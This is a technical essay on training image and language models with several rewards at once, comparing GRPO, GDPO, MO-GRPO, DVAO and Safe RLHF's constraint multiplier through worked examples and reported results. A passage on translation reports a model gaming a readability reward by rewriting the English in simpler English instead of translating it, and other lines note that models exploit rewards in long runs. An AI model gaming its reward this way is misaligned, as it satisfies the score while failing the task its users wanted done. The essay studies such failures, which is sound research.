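These results come from Liang and colleagues' own method, PPO with a critic. GRPO, which they ran for comparison, kept between 51% and 89% of each gain. In one exception, the older policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues reached an HPS of 0.2995 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in joint training but only 0.2752 when trained on HPS alone. Training on CLIPScore may have helped raise HPS, or the single-reward run may have scored low by chance. It is hard to tell because Liang and colleagues report one number per setting.

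The share of the single-reward gain that joint training keeps is also a poor measure of speed. Suppose a score approaches its ceiling exponentially and joint training slows it threefold. If the single-reward run covers 63% of the distance to the ceiling, the joint run covers 28% and keeps 45% of the gain. If the single-reward run covers 99%, the joint run covers 78% and keeps 79% of the gain. GenEval on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium finished close to its maximum of 1, so joint training could have kept 93% of the gain despite a large slowdown.

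### What the comparison leaves open

Liang and colleagues say that slower progress is expected because the three rewards can partly conflict. That may be true, but the joint runs also differed from the single-reward runs in their prompts, which came in equal parts from three datasets, one for each reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an iteration used 3,840 pictures. If the joint run used the same number, only 1,280 of them came from GenEval prompts. A reward that got a third of the training signal, and whose score rose in a straight line, would keep 33% of its gain even without any conflict. Every share in the table is well above 33%.

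It is also unclear which rewards scored which pictures. Liang and colleagues write in their appendix that each training item has a prompt, a weight, a "reward type" and some metadata, which suggests that each picture received only the reward that matched its prompt. In that case no picture involved a trade-off between rewards, and the rewards could interfere only through the shared network. But they also write that adding HPS gave the GenEval pictures richer backgrounds, which is easier to explain if HPS scored those pictures too. GenEval can't have scored more than about a third of the pictures, because only its own prompts come with a list of required objects.

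On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, something other than a lack of relevant prompts probably held back CLIPScore and HPS in joint training. The single-reward runs used 384 pictures per iteration for CLIPScore and HPS, and 3,840 for GenEval. Liang and colleagues do not give the number for the joint run. If it was 3,840, the CLIPScore and HPS datasets each supplied 1,280 pictures, over three times as many as in the single-reward runs, so a shortage of pictures can't explain why those scores rose less. If it was 384, GenEval kept 93% of its gain with a thirtieth of the pictures. The larger number seems more likely, since Liang and colleagues found that small batches made the comparison methods unstable.

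### Fewer prompts and less weight

The simplest cause of a slowdown is that each reward gets fewer useful pictures. When the budget is fixed, a prompt for a portrait takes the place of a prompt for four giraffes. *FEAST* (2026) describes the same competition between subject areas in language models when the number of responses is fixed.

Giving each reward a smaller weight can also slow the rise in its score. With three equally weighted rewards, each supplies a third of the combined score. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Liang and colleagues used, rescale the gradient, so the model may move about as far per update as it would with one reward, but that movement is divided among three.

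The rewards may not influence training equally. Liang and colleagues normalised the advantages over the whole batch rather than separately for each reward. GenEval jumps between 0 and 1, while CLIPScore varies by a few hundredths, so equal weights can still leave GenEval with most of the influence. This fits the results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where GenEval kept the largest share of its gain. It fits less well with the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where HPS kept the largest share.

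Language models show similar imbalances. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that tasks with larger gradients dominated the updates but did not produce larger learning gains. *SMOPD* (2026) reports that a rarely earned reward can provide too weak a training signal even when training normalises each reward separately.

### Pictures that inform only one reward

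*MARBLE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further cause: *specialist samples*, or pictures that are informative for only some of the rewards. A picture of a cat, for example, gives no information about whether the model can spell. Among the pictures examined from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, high advantages were concentrated on the reward that matched the prompt, such as OCR for a prompt that asked for text. Few pictures were above average on all five rewards.

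Summing the rewards dilutes this information. Suppose there are five rewards with weights of 1/5, each normalised to a standard deviation of 1 among pictures for the same prompt. One picture of a shop sign is spelled unusually well and has an OCR advantage of +2. It would get that full advantage in a run on OCR alone, but in the joint run OCR contributes only $2/5 = 0.4$. If the other four rewards are unrelated to spelling and to one another, their combined contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4}/5 = 0.4$.

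The picture's total advantage therefore averages 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the other contributions follow a normal distribution, about 16% of such well-spelled pictures have a negative advantage, and training makes them less likely. Rescaling the combined advantage doesn't change that percentage, since it scales the signal and the noise equally.

The mix of prompts dilutes the signal further. Suppose only a fifth of the prompts ask for text. For the rest, such as a prompt for a cat, every picture gets the same OCR score, so the OCR advantage is zero. Together with the earlier factor of 1/5, this means that OCR contributes, averaged over the batch, $1/5 \times 1/5 = 1/25$ as much as it would in a run on text prompts alone.

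The noise from the other rewards averages out over enough pictures. In a sum of $K$ unrelated rewards with equal weights and spreads, each reward accounts for $1/K$ of the variance in the advantage, so estimating one reward's gradient as precisely as in a single-reward run takes roughly $K$ times as many pictures. Five rewards can therefore slow one another down even if none of them conflict.

It is less certain how much of the slowdown in real training comes from specialist samples. If specialist samples were the main problem with a plain weighted sum, OCR and GenEval scores should be hurt most, because few prompts suit those rewards. Zhao and colleagues compared a weighted sum of five rewards with their own method, which keeps a separate advantage for each reward and adjusts the balance between them during training. They also tested a version of their method with all five weights fixed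 at 0.2.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.300 |
| Separate advantages, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.346 |
| Separate advantages, adjusted weights | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.355 |

With the weighted sum, GenEval and OCR came close to the best result, while PickScore and HPS, which apply to every picture, were much further behind. Differences in scale explain this better than specialist samples do. Doubling the weights of GenEval and OCR in the sum barely moved either score, and HPS dropped to 0.285. But once each reward had its own normalised advantage, GenEval and OCR lagged under equal weights, as expected from dilution. Dilution seems to be a real effect that the larger problem of scale had hidden.

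### Rewards that matter at different steps

A reward can also be uninformative for part of the denoising process. A picture's layout takes shape while the picture is still mostly noise, and its fine detail comes later. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each denoising step adds to a reward's ability to distinguish good pictures from ordinary ones. It did this by adding noise to pictures from a stronger generator, having Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium finish them many times, and scoring the results. For GenEval and OCR, most of the gain came in the early, noisy steps, while for CLIPScore, HPS and PickScore it was spread more evenly. A fixed weight gives a reward the same influence at every step, regardless of how informative the reward is there.

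They then moved each reward's weight towards its informative steps without changing its total. In training on CLIPScore, HPS, PickScore and OCR, this raised the average score on each of the four. CLIPScore rose from 0.313 to 0.320 and HPS from 0.288 to 0.303, and PickScore improved in all 15 matched pairs of runs. The OCR gain of 0.007 was well within the variation between random seeds. Some of the slowdown in this set-up was therefore avoidable, because re-timing could not have improved several scores at once if they had already been at the limit of what they could reach together. When GenEval replaced OCR, however, re-timing made no clear difference to any of the four scores.

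### Separating conflict from the other causes

True conflict between rewards may also be a cause, since under the covariance law a reward rises less when it covaries negatively with the others. Zhao and colleagues found that the weighted-sum update pointed against at least one reward's gradient in four of the five batches they measured. But a slowdown by itself is weak evidence of conflict, because every other cause listed also produces one.

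An experiment to separate them would have to keep both the number of relevant pictures and the total compute equal. This is impossible if each reward has its own dataset, because a joint run must either give each reward fewer pictures or generate more pictures in total. But CLIPScore and HPS can score a picture for any prompt, so the simplest solution is to use GenEval prompts throughout. The runs below would all use the same number of updates, normalise each reward separately and generate several pictures per prompt.

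| Rewards | Pictures per update | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 3,840 | The starting point for the other runs |
| GenEval | 1,280 | A lower GenEval score than at the start measures the cost of fewer pictures |
| GenEval, with CLIPScore and HPS shuffled among pictures for the same prompt | 3,840 | A lower score than at the start measures the cost of less weight and more noise |
| GenEval, CLIPScore and HPS | 3,840 | A lower score than with shuffling indicates conflict, and a higher one indicates that the rewards help each other |
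| GenEval with only CLIPScore, and GenEval with only HPS | 3,840 | A higher score than with all three points to the missing reward as a cause of the slowdown |

The shuffled scores serve as a control because they have the same spread as the real scores but are unrelated to the pictures. Each experiment would need several random seeds, since the differences between experiments could be small.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates pictures as sequences of tokens, with different rewards but the same prompts and schedule. Training on HPS alone lowered the scores for getting the right objects, and training on an object detector alone lowered the scores for visual appeal. Training on both gave steadier but more moderate gains. Every run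 used the same prompts, so a shortage of relevant ones can't explain these results. The drops in the single-reward runs suggest that the two rewards conflict, but the joint run also had to divide its updates between them, and there was no placebo run to measure how much that reduced the gains.

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each prompt a tag for one reward, scored its pictures with that reward only, and normalised the advantages separately for each reward. This removes the weighted sum, along with its dilution and noise. Their model, FLUX.1-dev with a language model that rewrites the prompts, still scored a little lower than when trained on each reward separately: 0.93 instead of 0.97 on GenEval, 0.96 instead of 0.98 on OCR, and 23.94 instead of 24.05 on PickScore. If FLUX.1-dev's original GenEval score is taken as 0.66, joint training kept about 87% of the gain. Fewer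 prompts per reward and the shared network could both explain the shortfall. They do not say whether the runs had equal training budgets, and with scores this close to the maximum, much of a delay would not show.

Other experiments remove one reward at a time. In medical image generation, *CRAFT* (2026) found that removing a reward mainly lowered the score it was meant to improve, in one case from 0.520 to 0.471. *AeSlides* (2026), which trained a language model to lay out slides, found the same for all four of its rewards, but also found that a reward for good use of white space improved visual balance. These results show that the rewards mainly improve different scores and sometimes help each other. To measure a slowdown, one would check whether the remaining scores rise faster after a reward is removed.

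Language-model experiments often balance their data, which stops any one subject area from dominating through size alone. *CARE-RL* (2026) uses 8,000 prompts for each of three areas, and *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) includes a joint run with equal amounts of data from four areas in every batch. Each of those four areas still gets only a quarter of the data it would get in a single-subject run of the same size. Even so, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) shows that training on mathematics and chat together, with one reward model for both, can keep the gains in mathematics and add most of the gains in chat.

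### When slower progress matters

If a joint run keeps improving and eventually reaches the single-reward scores, it only needs more compute to catch up, and its total can still be no more than that of the separate runs combined. The three single-reward runs by Liang and colleagues took 900 iterations in total and produced three models, while the joint run took 300 and produced one. For someone who wants a single model that does everything, a fair comparison would give the joint run 900 iterations before counting its lower scores as a loss. In language models, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that joint training performed about as well as training separate models and merging them, and used fewer GPU-hours.

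The slower rise becomes a permanent shortfall if one model can't reach the single-reward scores on all the rewards at once. More training then moves the model along the Pareto front or leaves it where it is. Distinguishing this from a delay requires a run longer than 300 iterations, with a learning rate that hasn't shrunk so far that every score levels off anyway.

A score that rises slowly may also never catch up. Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early, because in a long run the model can learn to exploit its rewards even when there are several of them. If it starts exploiting the fast rewards before the slow one has caught up, there is no good time to stop. Wang and colleagues also point out that GRPO learns little from near-identical pictures, so a reward that improves quickly and narrows the range of pictures could leave the model with little to learn from a slower reward.

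A slower rise in a score is sometimes no loss, because the score is only a proxy. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well pictures from the larger Janus-Pro model matched their prompts. The untrained model scored 0.434, training on HPS alone lowered this to 0.416, and training on the object detector alone raised it to 0.445. The model trained on both scored 0.478, even though its gains on the two rewards had been more moderate.

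## Normalising and weighting the rewards

In a weighted sum, a reward's influence depends on its weight, on how much its scores vary among outputs for the same prompt, and on whether training normalises the rewards before or after adding them.

### Adding first, normalising afterwards

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add up the rewards for each output and then normalise the totals within the group. Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO as an alternative, use a small example to show what information this loses. A language model gives two outputs for one prompt. Each output can pass or fail each of two checks, so its total reward is 0, 1 or 2.

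Suppose two outputs have total rewards of 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$), so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. With totals of 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. An output that beats the other on both checks therefore gets no larger advantage than one that beats it on a single check.

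GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) changes the order of operations:

1. Normalise each reward $m$ within the group: $A_m^{(i)} = \dfrac{r_m^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r_m)}{\text{std}(r_m)}$.
2. Add the results, with weights if desired: $A^{(i)} = \sum_m w_m A_m^{(i)}$.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch of prompts: $\hat A^{(i)} = \dfrac{A^{(i)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

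| Totals | Checks on which the outputs differ | GRPO | GDPO, after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | Both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | One | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Step 3 divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Because the divisor is the same for all of them, a pair that differs on both checks still gets advantages twice as large as a pair that differs on only one. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge.

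GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. If three outputs each pass exactly one check, the first two passing check A and the third passing check B, their totals are all 1 and GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero. Step 1 of GDPO gives them advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for check A and the opposite values for check B, so with equal weights they cancel in step 2. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, but this is true only of the values from step 1.

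Rewards on a continuous scale have the same problem. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained image-captioning models with rewards for precision, coverage and good writing. They point out that GRPO can't distinguish two captions with the same total reward, even if one is accurate but badly written and the other is well written but inaccurate. Normalising each reward separately usually distinguishes them, because it rescales the rewards by different amounts. It also worked better than GRPO in their experiments.

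A simpler fix would be to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. Liu and colleagues counted how many different sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of outputs or rewards grows. Removing the division added only a few, while GDPO added many. The count alone is weak evidence, because extra distinctions help only if they favour better outputs.

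### The reward with the largest spread

A raw sum has another fault. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the GRPO advantage is

$$\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation among outputs for the same prompt. This is a special case of a theorem by Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*. (Their version has no weights, but a weight simply rescales a reward.) What counts is the weight times the spread. In their simulated example, two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, which gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98.

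The imbalance can be far greater for image rewards. Suppose half the images for a prompt pass an all-or-nothing GenEval check, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and their CLIPScores have a standard deviation of 0.02. With equal weights, the advantage has a correlation of almost 1 with GenEval but only 0.04 with CLIPScore. Giving CLIPScore ten times the weight of GenEval raises its correlation to only 0.37, and the two correlations become equal only at 25 times the weight.

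Ichihara and colleagues published their remedy, MO-GRPO, a few months before GDPO. It consists of steps 1 and 2 of GDPO with equal weights. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, MO-GRPO gives each a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

The MO-GRPO paper tested the method by training small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability (jReadability). The readability scores varied more, and GRPO mostly raised those. On Llama-3.2-3B, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model rephrased the English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and received a readability score of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO raised readability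 only to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66, but the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time.

The results were similar for translation into Chinese. Before training, the Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of cases. It failed in 68.7% after GRPO and in 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

Two simpler remedies worked nearly as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's failures fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. In the Japanese task, they also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and using those values throughout training. This also prevented the exploit, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting the rewards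 on a comparable scale, which doesn't have to be recomputed for every group. However, the fixed values can be wrong for a different kind of text.

### What separate normalisation cannot fix

Dividing by a reward's spread is harmless when the spread reflects real differences in quality. When a reward barely varies within a group, the division turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Here are the four giraffe pictures from earlier, now with an invented preference score that is almost the same for all of them:

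| Picture | Giraffes (4 requested) | Preference score | Counting advantage | Preference advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2999 | +0.82 | −1.41 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3000 | +0.82 | 0 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3001 | −1.63 | +1.41 | −0.22 |

Training pushes harder against picture 1, which has the right number of giraffes, than against picture 4, which has three too few. The cause is a difference of 0.0002 in a preference score, which could easily be noise. Summing the raw rewards would have ranked these pictures sensibly.

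Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive the general rule. When training normalises each reward separately, the combined advantage responds to a small change in reward $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{G} - \frac{A_k^2}{G}\right).$$

The factor $1/\sigma_k$ is about 3 for the counting reward and about 14,000 for the preference score. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, rely on the constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator to stabilise a reward that hardly varies. That works only if the spread is about as small as the constant. (They also found GDPO about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average, in training a model to answer questions about images.)

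Pass/fail rewards have a milder version of the problem. If 15 of 16 outputs pass a length check, the one that fails gets a length advantage of −3.87. If that output is also correct, on a problem that half the outputs solve, its correctness advantage is only +1, so its two advantages sum to −2.87. GRPO, which adds the raw rewards before normalising, would give the same output −0.88. Separate normalisation therefore still penalises a failure heavily when the model almost always passes the check.

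It also doesn't change the correlations between rewards. Ichihara and colleagues trained a model on two opposed rewards, one from a reward model that favours long answers and one from a rule that favours answers close to a reference length. With Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. They regard staying close to the original model as the right behaviour when rewards are opposed, but it would be equally fair to say that the two rewards cancelled and the model learned very little.

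Normalisation also does not determine how much influence each reward should have. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is a poor choice when safety matters more than style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

### GDPO on tool calling

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, using 4,000 training examples, four outputs per prompt and 100 training steps. These are averages over five runs on a public tool-calling benchmark:

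| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO does better than GRPO on every measure, though on the larger model its lead in format is only 0.6 points. The experiment doesn't show whether GDPO did better by preserving distinctions that GRPO loses or by correcting for the rewards' different scales. Correctness scores run from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so a raw sum would favour correctness even if GRPO lost no distinctions. Running GRPO with correctness rescaled to between 0 and 1 would separate the two explanations.

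Without the division, GRPO learned correctness about as well as GDPO did in training but never learned the format, hence the 0% in the table. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A more specific explanation is that in many groups the outputs differ only in format. Dividing by the standard deviation scales those small differences up to the size of the differences in other groups. Without it, such a group produces advantages of at most 1, while a group that differs in correctness can produce advantages several times larger. If so, GRPO could learn the format only because of its much-criticised division.

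### GDPO on mathematics

In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, scoring each 0 or 1. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 outputs per problem. Under both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned to keep within the length limit in about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered further under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall under GRPO and the longest responses began to grow again, while both measures kept improving under GDPO.

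This table gives the percentage accuracy after GRPO and after GDPO, with the untrained model's accuracy in brackets. Bold marks the cells where GRPO did at least as well as GDPO.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 / 86.2 (84.3) | **94.1 / 93.9** (93.6) | **93.9 / 93.9** (94.6) |
| AIME | 23.1 / 29.4 (29.8) | 50.2 / 53.1 (55.4) | 54.6 / 56.9 (63.7) |
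| AMC | 64.5 / 69.0 (62.0) | 83.8 / 84.0 (82.9) | **85.2 / 84.3** (84.5) |
| Minerva | 43.5 / 44.0 (38.4) | 53.2 / 53.8 (49.8) | **52.4 / 51.9** (50.7) |
| Olympiad | 44.3 / 46.6 (44.1) | **60.2 / 59.7** (58.2) | 66.8 / 67.5 (65.7) |

GDPO does clearly better on the smallest model. On the other two models, it does better in five comparisons, worse in four and ties in one. Many of the gaps are small. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so GDPO's 2.9-point lead on it with the 7B model amounts to less than one problem.

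On AIME, the hardest test, both methods left all three models less accurate than before training. Both also lowered Qwen3's score on MATH. Some loss is unsurprising, since before training the models went over 4,000 tokens on 71% to 92% of their AIME answers, and training mostly stopped them from writing answers that long.

GDPO improves on GRPO more consistently in length control. It had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons, for example 0.2% against 2.1% on AIME with the 7B model. One would expect this from a method that penalises rare failures heavily.

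Code generation gave a similar result. With rewards for passing tests and for short, correct responses, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four test sets. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO had fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs.

### Why a smaller weight often changes little

A developer who cares more about correctness than length would naturally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a *conditioned* length reward, which a response earns only if it is short and its answer is correct. Each table cell gives AIME accuracy followed by the share of responses over the length limit, both in per cent. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of its responses were over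 the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by little more than a point. Only at 0.25 did it clearly rise, and even then more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit. (The lower weights weren't entirely useless. GRPO's AIME accuracy rose a little with each cut.)

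Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time with a long response and 30% of the time with a short one. If the reward is a raw sum with a length weight of $w$, long responses earn 0.40 on average and short ones earn $0.30 + w$. Short responses have the higher average reward whenever $w$ is above 0.10, so all four weights in the table lead to the same behaviour, though the weight affects how fast the model reaches it. On a problem that the model never solves, any positive weight favours short responses, because only the length reward differs between responses.

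With the conditioned reward, short responses earn $0.30 + 0.30w$, so they earn more than long ones only if $w$ is above 1/3. A weight of 0.5 now favours short responses, while a weight of 0.25 favours long ones. If the model could solve the problem only 15% of the time with a short response, the weight would have to exceed 1.67 to favour short responses. The reward gives the model no reason to be brief on problems it never solves.

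Conditioning one reward on another can also change their covariance from negative to positive, so that they no longer conflict. In the earlier example of a model that answers a problem in four ways, accuracy and conciseness had a covariance of −0.14. If conciseness counts only for correct answers, the covariance becomes $0.1 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = +0.06$. Under the covariance law, accuracy then rises for any positive weights on the two rewards.

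The AIME results fit this account. At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO gained less accuracy and lost more control over length. With conditioning, lowering the weight had a visible effect, though for GDPO nearly all of it came from the first reduction, from 1.0 to 0.75.

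These runs also provide the best evidence for GDPO. Averaged over the five tests, GRPO needed a weight of 0.25 on the conditioned length reward to reach 70.6% accuracy, and 20.2% of its responses exceeded the length limit. GDPO reached 70.4% with a weight of 1, and 4.9% of its responses exceeded the limit.

Conditioning can also control length. Ye and colleagues reward a caption for good writing only if its length is within a certain range of a reference caption's. They preferred this to a steady penalty, which could pull the model towards the reference length before it had explored other options.

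### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight doesn't adjust when the model does well on one reward and falls behind on another. COVER is meant to correct this by raising a reward's weight when that reward's covariance with the total is low. Other methods set the weights from gradients, and two more need only the scores.

Lu and colleagues keep a record of the best trade-offs found so far and measure their *hypervolume*, the volume of the region of possible scores that at least one recorded checkpoint matches or beats. After each training step they test the model on a validation set and work out how much it adds to this volume, $\Delta HV$. They then multiply all the rewards in the next step by

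$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV).$$

The multiplier is 0.5 if the model found no better trade-off and approaches 2 if it found a much better one.

This gives every reward the same multiplier, so their relative weights don't change. It acts more like a learning rate that rises when training is going well. In standard GRPO it shouldn't have even that effect, since doubling every reward also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the advantages unchanged.

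Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences with GRPO. With an emphasis on accuracy, for example, their method scored 0.850 on mathematics, against 0.832 for the fixed weights. With balanced weights, it scored 0.825 against 0.832. Unless their version of GRPO omits the division, these gaps are variation between runs. The accuracy gaps were no larger with REINFORCE and a related method, RLOO, where the multiplier does have an effect. They ranged from −0.010 to +0.016, so the evidence for the hypervolume rule is weak.

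Jiang and colleagues take almost the opposite approach to GDPO. Their method, DVAO (dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization), normalises each reward within the group and then weights it by its spread:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}.$$

A reward that hardly varies in a group gets little weight there, which removes the noise problem in the giraffe example. But multiplying by $\sigma_k$ undoes the division by $\sigma_k$, and the formula simplifies to

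$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \text{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary weighted sum minus its mean, so DVAO ranks the outputs in a group in the same order as GRPO, and a reward on a larger scale dominates again. In the example with two checks, DVAO gives ±0.71 in all three cases, as GRPO does.

DVAO's update differs from GRPO's only in size. DVAO's denominator is never smaller than GRPO's, and the gap grows as the rewards conflict more, so DVAO takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards disagree. With two equally weighted rewards of equal spread and correlation $\rho$, DVAO's advantages are $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times GRPO's. This factor is 1 when the rewards agree perfectly and 0.46 when their correlation is −0.58, as in the four-answer example.

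Jiang and colleagues tested it on mathematics with the same 4,000-token limit, equal weights and 16 outputs per problem. The figures are averages over five tests, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base accuracy | Within limit | Qwen3-8B-Base accuracy | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| GRPO on accuracy alone | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Add, then normalise (GRPO) | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
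| Normalise, then add (no batch step) | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

DVAO is the most accurate of the methods that use both rewards. On the 4B model it beats training on accuracy alone, but on the 8B model the length limit still lowers accuracy by about five points. DVAO is also more accurate than GRPO on tool calling, with 63.0% against 58.4% on a 7B model. DVAO restores none of the distinctions that GRPO loses, so those distinctions can't matter very much in these tasks.

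GDPO's collapse to half the untrained model's accuracy is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. Jiang and colleagues' "normalise, then add" method, which is GDPO without the batch step (step 3), did not collapse, which suggests that the batch step was the cause. But on tool calling with the 7B model, GDPO reached 60.1%, while the version without the batch step fell to 44.3%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The two groups also used different models and batch sizes. One number per setting is not enough to tell whether GDPO is fragile, this implementation had a fault or some runs went wrong.

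The disagreement over whether to divide by the spread arises from how the rewards were scaled. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments every reward lay between 0 and 1, so a large spread mostly reflected how much better some outputs were than others, which is what the model has to learn from. In the translation experiments the spread depended partly on each scorer's arbitrary units. A sensible default would be to put the rewards on a common fixed scale first, then let the spread within each group affect their weights. Even then, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, DVAO would give extra weight to a reward whose spread is large because of noise, and it may estimate the spread poorly from groups of four or fewer.

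### Limits enforced by a multiplier

Developers often find it easier to set an acceptable level of harm than to choose a weight, such as counting harm 1.7 times as much as helpfulness. Constrained training maximises one reward subject to a limit on another, and an algorithm finds the weight that keeps the other within its limit.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this to train a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost plus a safety margin, the aim is to maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C \le 0$. Training works on

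$$J_R - \lambda J_C,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ serves as the weight on safety and changes as training goes on. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of the method for models that also read images, gives the update as

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C,$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. While the model is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety gets more weight. Once the model is under it, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness takes over. The method also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so a multiplier of 4 means 20% of the weight on helpfulness and 80% on safety.

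After three rounds of training, the share of responses that human raters flagged as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the model considerably more helpful. Each round included new preference data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. A comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 better isolates the multiplier's effect. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than those from the changing multiplier.

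The limit applies only to the average. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero despite one very harmful response. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response and relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on each one.

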